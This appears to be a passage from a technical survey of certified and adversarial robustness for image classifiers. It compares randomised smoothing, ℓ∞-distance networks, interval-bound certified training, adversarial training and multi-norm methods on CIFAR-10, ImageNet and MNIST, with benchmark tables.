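With independent noise, a 95% vote requires a standard deviation of at least 1.9, almost twice the pixel range. The clean accuracy of denoised smoothing on ImageNet had already fallen to 56% at σ = 1.0. The bound for arbitrary noise is much weaker, and at a 95% vote it would still allow noise that a network can easily handle. Blum and colleagues describe Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d as almost optimal, which is true of how the required noise grows with d. However, their theorem does not rule out an improvement by a factor of 20 or more on ImageNet using suitable correlated noise.

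Kumar and colleagues prove a tighter bound for independent noise from the generalised Gaussian family, which includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. When the top class receives 99.9% of the vote, no member of this family can certify more than 3.4 times the Gaussian radius. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy at a fixed σ.

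Noise spread uniformly over an ℓ∞ ball is worse than Gaussian noise for certifying an ℓ∞ radius, even though it has the same shape as the attacker's allowed perturbations. If each entry of the noise lies between −b and b, the certified radius is always below 2b/d, so it shrinks as 1/d rather than 1/√d, the rate for Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the radius is below 0.08/255, even for a unanimous vote. It is this small because, in high dimensions, a cube shifted slightly along every axis overlaps little with the original.

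Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) reached a similar limit by a different argument in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They show that a certifier using only how often each label occurs under noise cannot obtain useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii above the order of 1/√d when the input dimension d is large.

### What it would take to avoid the limit

These results assume that the guarantee must hold for every base classifier, that the certifier uses only the vote shares, and that the noise acts on the full image. The theorems no longer apply if any of these assumptions is dropped, but each alternative has drawbacks.

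The classifier that adds up all entries is a worst case, and a real network may be much more robust. For a linear classifier that depends on a single entry, the true ℓ∞ radius is √d times the converted one. Proving the larger radius requires information about f, such as a limit on how fast its output changes under ℓ∞ perturbations. But if that limit is small enough to be useful, it is often enough to certify f without noise.

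The certifier could instead measure quantities beyond the vote shares, such as the gradient of the smoothed classifier. But *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* found that the computation needed to certify an ℓ∞ radius this way grows with d.

Reducing the dimension is more practical. A classifier could average each 7×7 block of an ImageNet photograph and add noise to the resulting 32×32 image. Averaging never increases the largest change to any entry, so an ℓ∞ certificate for the small image also holds for the original. The ℓ2 radius needed to cover ℓ∞ 4/255 then falls from 6.1 to 0.87. But the classifier loses most of the photograph's detail, and a radius of 0.87 is still hard to certify. Even on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, denoised smoothing certifies well under half of the images at that radius.

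### Networks built from ℓ∞ distances

A network can have an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1 by design. An ordinary neuron can multiply the size of an ℓ∞ perturbation by the ℓ1 norm of its weights. An ℓ∞-distance neuron instead compares its input x with a stored vector w and returns the largest difference, plus a constant:

u(x) = max |x_i − w_i| + b

If no entry of x changes by more than ε, neither the differences nor the largest of them changes by more than ε. The next layer's inputs therefore change by at most ε, and the same holds for each later layer up to the logits. This limit doesn't depend on the network's depth or on d. As with any network whose logits each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is half the margin, but here the radius is measured in ℓ∞. Certifying an image at 8/255 requires a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063, and one run of the network.

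These neurons are hard to train because the gradient of a maximum is nonzero for only one entry at a time. Training therefore normally starts with an ℓp distance for a moderate p, which depends on every entry, and raises p until the distance is close to a maximum.

SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, extends the ℓ∞-distance neuron. Its neurons sort the differences from largest to smallest and take a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If the differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the ℓ∞-distance neuron returns 0.4, and a SortNet neuron with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 returns 0.31. Changing every input by at most ε changes each sorted value by at most ε, so the Lipschitz constant is still 1. The paper argues that sorting matters because standard Lipschitz networks cannot represent some simple functions, such as the k-th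 largest entry, without losing robustness in ℓ∞.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, list SortNet with 40.4% certified accuracy and 54.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That certified accuracy is about five points higher than that of any ReLU network they list. But at 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.9%, about eight points lower than the best ReLU network's. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, it is 18.2%, ten points lower than the best ReLU network's.

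### Training an ordinary network with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies an ordinary network by tracking the range of values that each neuron can take. At the input, each entry has a centre μ, its value in the image, and a radius r, initially ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b maps these to

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends of each range separately. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, the image has a certificate. In practice, certifiers get a tighter result by merging the last layer with the subtraction of the two logits.

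IBP is fast, but it ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons both compute x + 2. Their difference is always 0, but IBP bounds each neuron between 1 and 3, and therefore bounds their difference between −2 and 2. Such errors grow exponentially with depth, so IBP certifies almost nothing on a network that was not trained for it.

Verifiers based on branch and bound are slower but more precise. They take a ReLU that might be on or off within the allowed set, treat the two cases separately, and compute tighter bounds for each. They keep splitting until they have proved every case, found an adversarial example or run out of time. The number of cases can double with every split. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allows up to 600 seconds per image.

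The earliest methods based on IBP trained the network on the highest loss that the bounds allow. This gives good certificates but low clean accuracy. Newer methods mix this loss with the loss on adversarial examples from PGD, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss:

- SABR finds an adversarial example and applies IBP only to a small box around it.
- TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and a PGD attack to the rest. STAPS combines this with SABR's small box.
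- MTL-IBP adds the two losses with weights 1 − α and α. CC-IBP instead mixes the logit differences from which the losses are computed.
- CC-Dist adds a teacher to CC-IBP. The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design, and the student learns to match its activations just before the last layer.
- AD-CERT replaces the PGD part of MTL-IBP with a teacher. The student learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

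The mixed losses no longer bound the worst case, but the certificates remain valid because they come from the verifier after training.

### Accuracy at 2/255 and 8/255

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods with the same code and verifier and with careful tuning. Most of the results in the tables below are theirs. The CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages over six runs, and the AD-CERT and SortNet figures come from Melis and colleagues. Every network except SortNet is CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10.

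| ℓ∞ 2/255 | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 88.7 | about 0 | 72.4 |
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 |
| STAPS | 77.1 | 64.2 | 66.1 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 67.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.4 | 70.6 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 68.4 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | not reported |

| ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
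| PGD adversarial training | 78.7 | about 0 | 35.9 |
| EDAC adversarial training | 79.0 | about 0 | 42.5 |
| IBP | 48.5 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| SABR | 52.7 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| STAPS | 51.5 | 35.1 | 35.5 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.3 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| CC-Dist | 55.2 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| AD-CERT | 53.7 | 35.8 | 36.7 |
| SortNet | 54.8 | 40.4 | not reported |

The attack is AutoAttack for CC-Dist, AD-CERT and the adversarially trained networks. For IBP, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues used PGD together with the verifier's own search for adversarial examples, which they found slightly stronger than AutoAttack on these networks. "About 0" means the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. For similar networks, De Palma certified 1.2% of 500 images at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

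At 8/255, newer training methods have raised clean accuracy by several points over IBP but have barely improved certified accuracy for ReLU networks. AD-CERT leads IBP by 0.6 points. De Palma's repeated runs of CC-Dist have a standard deviation of about half a point, so a single run cannot establish a lead that small. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. SortNet has a clearer lead, since its certified accuracy of 40.4% exceeds even AD-CERT's 36.7% accuracy under attack. SortNet is therefore more robust than AD-CERT, however tight AD-CERT's certificates are.

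Direct certification has a smaller advantage at 2/255, where smoothing followed by conversion comes within three points of AD-CERT at almost the same clean accuracy. The largest LipNeXt network, converted to ℓ∞ 1.95/255, certifies about nine points less than AD-CERT, but its clean accuracy is more than 13 points higher. LipNeXt used generated training data and far more parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certification method. At 8/255, however, smoothing is at least nine points behind every directly certified network in the table.

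Comparisons between the two distillation methods also depend on the setup. When Melis and colleagues trained both with the same code and teacher, AD-CERT certified 65.2% at 2/255 and CC-Dist 59.8%. But De Palma's own runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.4%, so most of that difference probably comes from the teacher or the tuning. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap.

These methods become less accurate on harder datasets, even at smaller radii. At a radius of 1/255, AD-CERT has 40.1% clean and 28.2% certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, and CC-Dist has 28.6% clean and 14.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The usual attack radius on full-size ImageNet is four times as large.

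### Why looser bounds can train better

IBP gives some of the loosest bounds of any verifier, but training on tighter bounds sometimes raises certified accuracy and sometimes lowers it. CROWN-IBP uses straight-line limits on each ReLU, which are tighter than ranges. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, it certified 57.1% at 2/255, about one point more than IBP, but 32.6% at 8/255, nearly three points less. It also did better than IBP on Tiny-ImageNet, but it was behind the best IBP-based methods in all of these tests.

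One explanation is that tighter bounds are harder to optimise. Many of them use different straight lines depending on the neuron's range, so a small change in the weights can switch the line and make the loss jump. IBP's bounds change more smoothly. Researchers have recently tried to smooth the loss from tighter bounds, but according to Mao and colleagues, the loosest bounds are still the most effective for training.

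The other explanation is that training on IBP's initially loose bounds pushes the network towards weights for which they are nearly exact. For example, IBP's final network at 8/255 has a certified accuracy only 0.2 points below its accuracy under attack. Mao and colleagues measure how tight the bounds are with propagation tightness, the ratio of the best possible bound's width to that of the IBP bound, computed on a linear approximation of the network. A ratio near 1 means that the IBP bound is almost as tight as possible.

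However, making the bounds tight severely restricts the weights. Mao and colleagues found that, for small radii, the networks with the best certified accuracy had the loosest IBP bounds, and the most accurate ones had a ratio close to 0. A precise verifier can certify such networks even though IBP cannot. For large radii, the relation was less clear, and relaxing the restriction could lower certified accuracy. This may be why the mixed losses gain eight or nine points over IBP at 2/255 but almost nothing at 8/255.

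### The cost in empirical robustness

For AD-CERT at 8/255, true robust accuracy lies between 35.8% and 36.7%, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by less than one point. Its adversarially trained teacher, which has the same architecture, has 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The gap in clean accuracy is larger, with 73.6% for the teacher and 53.7% for the AD-CERT student. At 2/255, the student trails its teacher by four points under attack and nine on clean images.

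These figures show that certified training lowers accuracy under the attacks now available, but not that the teacher is more robust. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 42.0%, because the verifier certified none of the images tried.

Certified training has this effect because it penalises a network for every adversarial example that IBP cannot rule out, including those that don't exist. Shrinking the network's weights or turning neurons off reduces this penalty. Mao and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more neurons active when a large radius required it, but none of the certified methods did. Melis and colleagues varied the weight α of the IBP loss between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet. As they lowered it, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

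Certified training loses much less accuracy on easy data. On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS has 98.5% certified accuracy and 98.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 99.0% under attack for EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training. The images that remain uncertified tend to be the same for every method, which suggests that some images are hard for all of them. At radius 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 test images remained uncertified for all six certified networks, whereas almost none would have if the networks' errors were independent.

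Mao and colleagues also report that certified training beats PGD training under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 36.1% accuracy against 35.9%. But their PGD network seems unusually weak. De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7 reached 41.6%, and EDAC reached 42.5% in the same benchmark, both more than five points above the certified training result.

All these networks were tuned for certified accuracy. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) instead tuned the weight of the IBP loss for accuracy under AutoAttack. They used Exp-IBP, which multiplies the adversarial loss raised to the power 1 − α by the IBP loss raised to the power α. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for CNN-7 after 160 epochs. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with five and ten attack steps.

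| | PGD-5 | PGD-10 | Exp-IBP | IBP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.3 | 40.1 | 38.4 | 29.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

At 8/255, the best setting of Exp-IBP beat PGD-5 but not PGD-10, and IBP could no longer certify any of Exp-IBP's predictions. IBP alone did much worse than the 35.5% it reached in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, which again shows how much tuning matters, but PGD-10 beat both results. At the two larger radii on CIFAR-10, IBP alone had the highest accuracy, and nearly all of it was certified. Its lead over PGD-10 is clear only at 24/255, since the confidence intervals overlap at 16/255. An accuracy of 16.7% is of little practical use when random guessing gives 10%. On CIFAR-100, PGD-10 was clearly better.

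The IBP loss was more useful when added to single-step adversarial training, which takes little compute. Such training can suddenly produce a network that resists single-step attacks but has almost no accuracy under multi-step ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The IBP term prevented this on CIFAR-10 at both 8/255 and 24/255. De Palma and colleagues got a similar effect from ForwAbs, a penalty on the width of the bounds that needs only one extra run of the network, with its weights replaced by their absolute values.

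Network depth limits all of these methods. PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network common in adversarial training, began training with an IBP loss more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower CNNs. De Palma and colleagues could not train it with IBP alone under its usual schedule.

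## Training against ℓ∞ attacks, and against both norms

On CIFAR-10, networks trained on adversarial examples can keep more than 50% accuracy under strong ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255, with about 90% accuracy on clean images. Networks certified at that radius are far less accurate on clean images, but they have a proof of robustness. Training on adversarial examples can also make one network resist both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

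### The training objective and one PGD step

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss on the training images. The loss L(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the network f gives less probability to the correct label y. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss at the worst point of the allowed set:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where E is the average over the training images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a useful network, so an attack searches for a perturbation with a high loss, and the weights are then updated on the perturbed image.

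The usual attack is PGD. It starts at a random point in the allowed set and repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(g), −ε, ε)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and η is the step size. Suppose ε is 8/255 and η is 2/255. An entry with a change of 3/255 and a positive gradient moves to 5/255. An entry at 7/255 would move to 9/255, so the clipping returns it to 8/255. A second clipping keeps the image's own values between 0 and 1.

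Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, choose the step for each norm that, for a given size, would most increase the loss if it were locally linear. In ℓ∞, that step moves every entry by η, however small its gradient. In ℓ2, the step is η · g/‖g‖₂, which moves each entry in proportion to its gradient. In ℓ1, which measures the sum of the absolute changes, the whole step goes to the single entry with the largest gradient. Changing one entry at a time is too slow for training, so their ℓ1 attack spreads each step over many of the entries with the largest gradients.

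Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times the computation of ordinary training. Single-step training takes less computation but can suffer catastrophic overfitting. De Palma and colleagues describe two variants that reduce the risk. RS-FGSM starts from a random point and takes a step of 1.25ε. N-FGSM starts from noise of up to twice the allowed size and does not pull the result back into the allowed set. At large radii, both also need a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each image.

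### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Each attack addresses a different way a simple PGD test can overestimate robustness.

- **APGD on the cross-entropy loss** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best point so far. It catches defences that looked robust because the tester chose a poor step size.
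- **Targeted APGD** tries to push the image into each of several wrong classes in turn, using a loss based on ratios of logit differences. It catches defences whose logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.
- **FAB** looks for the closest misclassified point. It repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat one and moves towards it. It does not depend on the scale of the loss or on a step size chosen for one radius.
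- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps a change if the scores move towards a wrong class. It catches networks whose gradients are zero or misleading even though adversarial examples exist.

Large logits are a problem because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m is the margin. Once m exceeds about 104, this factor rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A defender could cause this without changing any prediction by multiplying the final layer's weights by 1,000. The loss in targeted APGD is unaffected because it divides the difference between two logits by another difference, so the factor of 1,000 cancels.

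Tramèr and Boneh found a natural example of misleading gradients. Their MNIST network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.3, learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0, and an ℓ∞ attacker cannot raise them above the threshold. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a few of them, but PGD in ℓ2 failed to find these changes because the gradient at those pixels is zero. Attacks that used only the predicted labels succeeded. Training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ examples together did not fix this. The resulting network seemed robust to gradient attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ2, but its accuracy fell to about 52% when Tramèr and Boneh added gradient-free attacks. The training examples had also been generated with PGD, so the network could lower its training loss by masking its gradients.

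### Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network of modest size, on CIFAR-10 and measured 84.2% clean accuracy and 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Mixing in part of the weight updates from ordinary training raised these figures to 84.5% and 48.3%.

Larger networks and extra data help much more. At the end of 2024, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at 8/255 had 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy. It was a convolutional network with more than 350 million parameters, trained partly on images from a diffusion model. The top-ranked ImageNet entry at 4/255 had 62.1% accuracy under attack and 78.8% clean accuracy. It was a transformer with about 200 million parameters, pre-trained on a larger collection of photographs.

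Both entries used MeanSparse, a step added after training that replaces activations close to their average with the average. Without it, the same two networks had 73.7% and 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. The replaced activations pass no gradient back, so an attack adapted to MeanSparse might remove some of the gain. New entries appear often, so any claim to the lead needs checking against the current leaderboard.

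### Why these networks seldom have a useful ℓ2 certificate

Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the points its attack finds, which are all close to training images, but a global Lipschitz constant must hold for all inputs, including those that look nothing like photographs. The training objective doesn't limit how much each layer can stretch distances, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can become very large.

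The product was at least about 10¹⁰ for the ResNet-110 that Delattre and colleagues measured, even after training with noise. With a margin of 5, the certified ℓ2 radius is then less than a billionth. The network may be far more robust than this bound guarantees.

Adversarial training makes networks somewhat easier to certify. De Palma and colleagues found that the interval-bound loss of trained CIFAR-10 networks fell as the number of attack steps used in training rose. They attribute this to multi-step training making the network more linear around each image.

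The effect is too small to give strong certificates. Jiang and colleagues ran a verifier on networks with PGD training and networks with certified ℓ2 training. The verifier computes bounds separately for each image, which is much more precise than using a global constant.

| ℓ2 certified accuracy (%) | PGD training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, radius 1.0 | 74.3 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | 23.3 | 71.2 |
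| CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | 10.2 | 56.6 |

A verifier can certify the ℓ2 robustness of an adversarially trained network on some inputs if the network is small enough. The standard architecture in these experiments has only seven layers, and such verifiers do not scale to the networks at the top of the leaderboards. Randomised smoothing does scale, but it would certify the vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, not the network itself.

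The certified-training figure at radius 0.5 is surprisingly high. It exceeds 49.0%, the best certified accuracy at the smaller radius of 108/255 for any Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-10 without generated data. Jiang and colleagues verified 1,000 images, so the sampling error is about 1.6 points, too small to explain the lead. An independent replication would be valuable.

### How robustness transfers between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

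On MNIST, robustness in one norm hardly transfers to the other. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network kept 91.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.3 but only 11.3% under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2. Their ℓ2-trained network kept 0.4% under the ℓ∞ attacks.

Robustness transfers better between the two norms on CIFAR-10, though more from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 than the reverse. The 2022 paper that introduced E-AT (described below) tested ResNet-18 networks with AutoAttack at the usual radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. The ℓ∞-trained network had about 48% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 60% under ℓ2 attack. The ℓ2-trained network had about 69% under ℓ2 attack but only 27% under ℓ∞ attack.

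The difference in radii probably explains much of this. Training at ℓ∞ 8/255 exposes the network to perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, more than three times the length the ℓ2 test allows. Training at ℓ2 0.5 exposes it only to perturbations far shorter than the longest in the ℓ∞ test.

Even so, attacks in the two norms find different perturbations. Jiang and colleagues attacked an ordinary MNIST network almost 10,000 times in each norm, with a radius of 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Every ℓ∞ perturbation was outside the ℓ2 ball, and 99% of the ℓ2 perturbations were outside the ℓ∞ ball. A defender who wants robustness in both norms therefore has reason to train against both.

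### Training on attacks in several norms

Most methods for several norms include ℓ1 as well. Their main measure is union accuracy, the share of test images that survive the attacks in every norm. The methods differ in which adversarial examples they use:

- **Average-case training (AVG)** attacks each image in every norm and averages the losses.
- **Worst-case training (MAX)** makes the same attacks but trains only on the example with the highest loss.
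- **Multi-steepest-descent training (MSD)** builds one perturbation. At every step of the attack, it tries the steepest step for each norm and keeps the one that gives the highest loss.
- **Random-sampled training** picks one norm at a time, so it takes about as much computation as training for a single norm. SAT picks among all three norms, and E-AT picks between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

Tramèr and Boneh introduced AVG, which minimises the average error over the attack types, and MAX, which minimises the error against an attacker who chooses the most damaging type for each image.

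RAMP adds two parts to worst-case training. Its authors argue that the main conflict is between the two norms whose balls have the largest volume, which are ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at the usual CIFAR-10 radii. For each image, RAMP then works as follows:

1. It runs APGD in both norms.
2. It computes the ordinary loss on the worse of the two examples.
3. If the network still classifies the ℓ∞ example correctly, RAMP adds a penalty for the difference between its predicted probabilities on the two examples. This pulls the ℓ1 prediction towards the correct ℓ∞ one.

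The other part, gradient projection, uses ordinary training. After each epoch, RAMP compares the weight changes that ordinary and adversarial training would make from the same starting point. In layers where the two changes point in broadly the same direction, it keeps a share of the ordinary change proportional to their agreement and weights that share equally with the adversarial change. In all other layers, it discards the ordinary change. On a ResNet-18, this adds about 6 seconds to a 78-second epoch.

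Jiang and Singh list the following CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. The attack is AutoAttack, with radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

| Method | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9 | 68.0 | 40.7 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 68.4 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 66.0 | 45.7 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 65.9 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
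| E-AT | 82.2 | 67.5 | 42.7 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 65.8 | 46.0 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

RAMP has the highest union accuracy, but its lead over MAX is 0.6 points, and both figures vary between runs by about that much. The methods that train on the worst example (MAX, MSD and RAMP) differ more clearly from those that average or sample (AVG and SAT). Their ℓ∞ accuracy is several points higher, but their ℓ2 accuracy is about two points lower and their clean accuracy about three points lower.

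The table also bounds the union accuracy for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ alone, which is at least the union accuracy over all three norms and at most the ℓ∞ accuracy. For RAMP, it is therefore between 44.6% and 46.0%, so almost every image that RAMP classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack was also classified correctly under the ℓ2 attack. Compared with the single-norm networks above, RAMP loses only about two points of accuracy in ℓ∞ and three in ℓ2, so the two kinds of empirical robustness are largely compatible at these radii.

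### Fine-tuning larger networks

Training a large network from scratch on several attacks takes a lot of compute. Briefly fine-tuning a network already trained against ℓ∞ attacks on several norms takes less. Fine-tuning on ℓ1 examples alone quickly destroys the network's ℓ∞ robustness, and Jiang and Singh saw a large drop after a single epoch. RAMP's penalty is meant to prevent this.

The table compares RAMP with E-AT on such networks. On ImageNet, the radii are 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 255 in ℓ1, and fine-tuning lasted one epoch. WideResNet-70-16 had extra training data, and XCiT-S is a small transformer.

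| Network | Method | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | E-AT | 89.6 | 76.7 | 54.4 | 58.0 | 51.6 |
| | RAMP | 90.6 | 74.6 | 54.7 | 57.9 | 53.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | E-AT | 68.4 | 51.8 | 38.1 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| | RAMP | 66.0 | 50.2 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | E-AT | 58.2 | 39.5 | 26.9 | 18.8 | 17.8 |
| | RAMP | 55.6 | 38.3 | 25.1 | 22.4 | 20.9 |

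RAMP has higher union accuracy than E-AT on ImageNet only because its ℓ1 accuracy is higher. Its ℓ2, ℓ∞ and clean accuracies are all lower, so a defender who does not need ℓ1 robustness may do better with E-AT.

The starting network also affects robustness in each norm. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 with RAMP, the one first trained against ℓ∞ attacks reached 45.5% in ℓ∞ and 66.4% in ℓ2, while the one first trained against ℓ2 attacks reached 41.6% in ℓ∞ and 69.1% in ℓ2.

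### Certified training for several norms

CURE, from Jiang and colleagues, applies similar ideas to certificates. It extends SABR, which trains on interval bounds for small boxes, to ℓ2. In the ℓ2 version, the attack follows the ℓ2 gradient and the box around the result is much smaller. Its variants combine the two losses in different ways:

- CURE-Joint adds them.
- CURE-Max uses the larger one.
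- CURE-Random applies each loss to half of every batch.
- CURE-Scratch starts from CURE-Max and adds gradient projection and bound alignment. Bound alignment is a penalty that makes the interval bounds for the two norms more similar, on images that the bounds already certify in one norm.
- CURE-Finetune applies bound alignment to a network that already has certified ℓ∞ training, for a fifth as many epochs.

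After training, a verifier checks each image in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ separately. The CIFAR-10 results below are certified accuracies at radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 1.0 in ℓ1.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 6.0 | 36.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 56.5 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Joint | 51.3 | 34.0 | 23.9 | 38.6 | 21.4 |
| CURE-Max | 51.5 | 19.5 | 33.9 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
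| CURE-Random | 53.0 | 28.0 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 28.1 | 34.2 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

Of the two additions to CURE-Scratch, bound alignment raised the union accuracy of CURE-Max from 16.8% to 23.6%, and gradient projection raised it to 26.3%. CURE-Finetune gains another three points, but its clean accuracy is more than nine points lower.

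Training against both norms reduces certified ℓ2 accuracy the most. CURE-Scratch loses only two points in ℓ∞ compared with ℓ∞ training alone. Compared with ℓ2 training alone, it certifies half as many images in ℓ2, and its clean accuracy is 29 points lower. In empirical training, adding the other norms lowered ℓ2 accuracy by only about three points. Some of the loss in CURE may come from representing the ℓ2 ball by boxes during training, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge makes the bounds less precise.

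The conflict is much weaker at smaller radii. With radii of 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.25 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ1, training for ℓ∞ alone gives a certified union accuracy of 60.3% on CIFAR-10. CURE-Scratch raises this only to 61.2% and lowers clean accuracy from 79.2% to 76.0%. On CIFAR-100 at the same radii, however, CURE-Scratch raises union accuracy from 14.8% to 30.4% and slightly improves clean accuracy.

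The union robustness figures in CURE's abstract (32.0% on MNIST, 25.8% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on Tiny-ImageNet) match its gains over ℓ∞ training, although the wording suggests that they are the accuracies reached. The best union accuracies at the larger radii are 70.5%, 29.3% and 23.5%, respectively. The Tiny-ImageNet results are based on only 170 images, which gives a standard error of about three points.

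### Tramèr and Boneh's argument that robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data, no classifier can be robust to two kinds of perturbation at once. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α.

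A classifier that uses only x₀ resists small ℓ∞ perturbations, because flipping x₀ between −1 and +1 requires changing that entry by 2. But an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can make that change. A classifier that sums the weak features resists this ℓ1 attacker, who can shift the sum by only 2, but an ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 2η, which changes their average from yη to −yη.

The theorem states that for ℓ∞ radius 2η and ℓ1 radius 2, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks. Guessing does just as well. A short argument explains why:

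1. The ℓ∞ attacker takes an input with label +1 and shifts its weak features. They now look like those of label −1, while x₀ still usually equals +1.
2. The ℓ1 attacker takes an input with label −1 and reverses x₀. Now x₀ usually equals +1, while the weak features still look like those of label −1.
3. The two results have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels. Whatever label a classifier gives such an input, it is right about one attack and wrong about the other.

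The theorem covers ℓ∞ with ℓ1, and Tramèr and Boneh extend it to other pairs of dual norms ℓp and ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p < 2. ℓ2 is its own dual, so the theorem does not directly cover ℓ2 with ℓ∞. They also prove a nearly equal conflict between ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations and shifts of the image.

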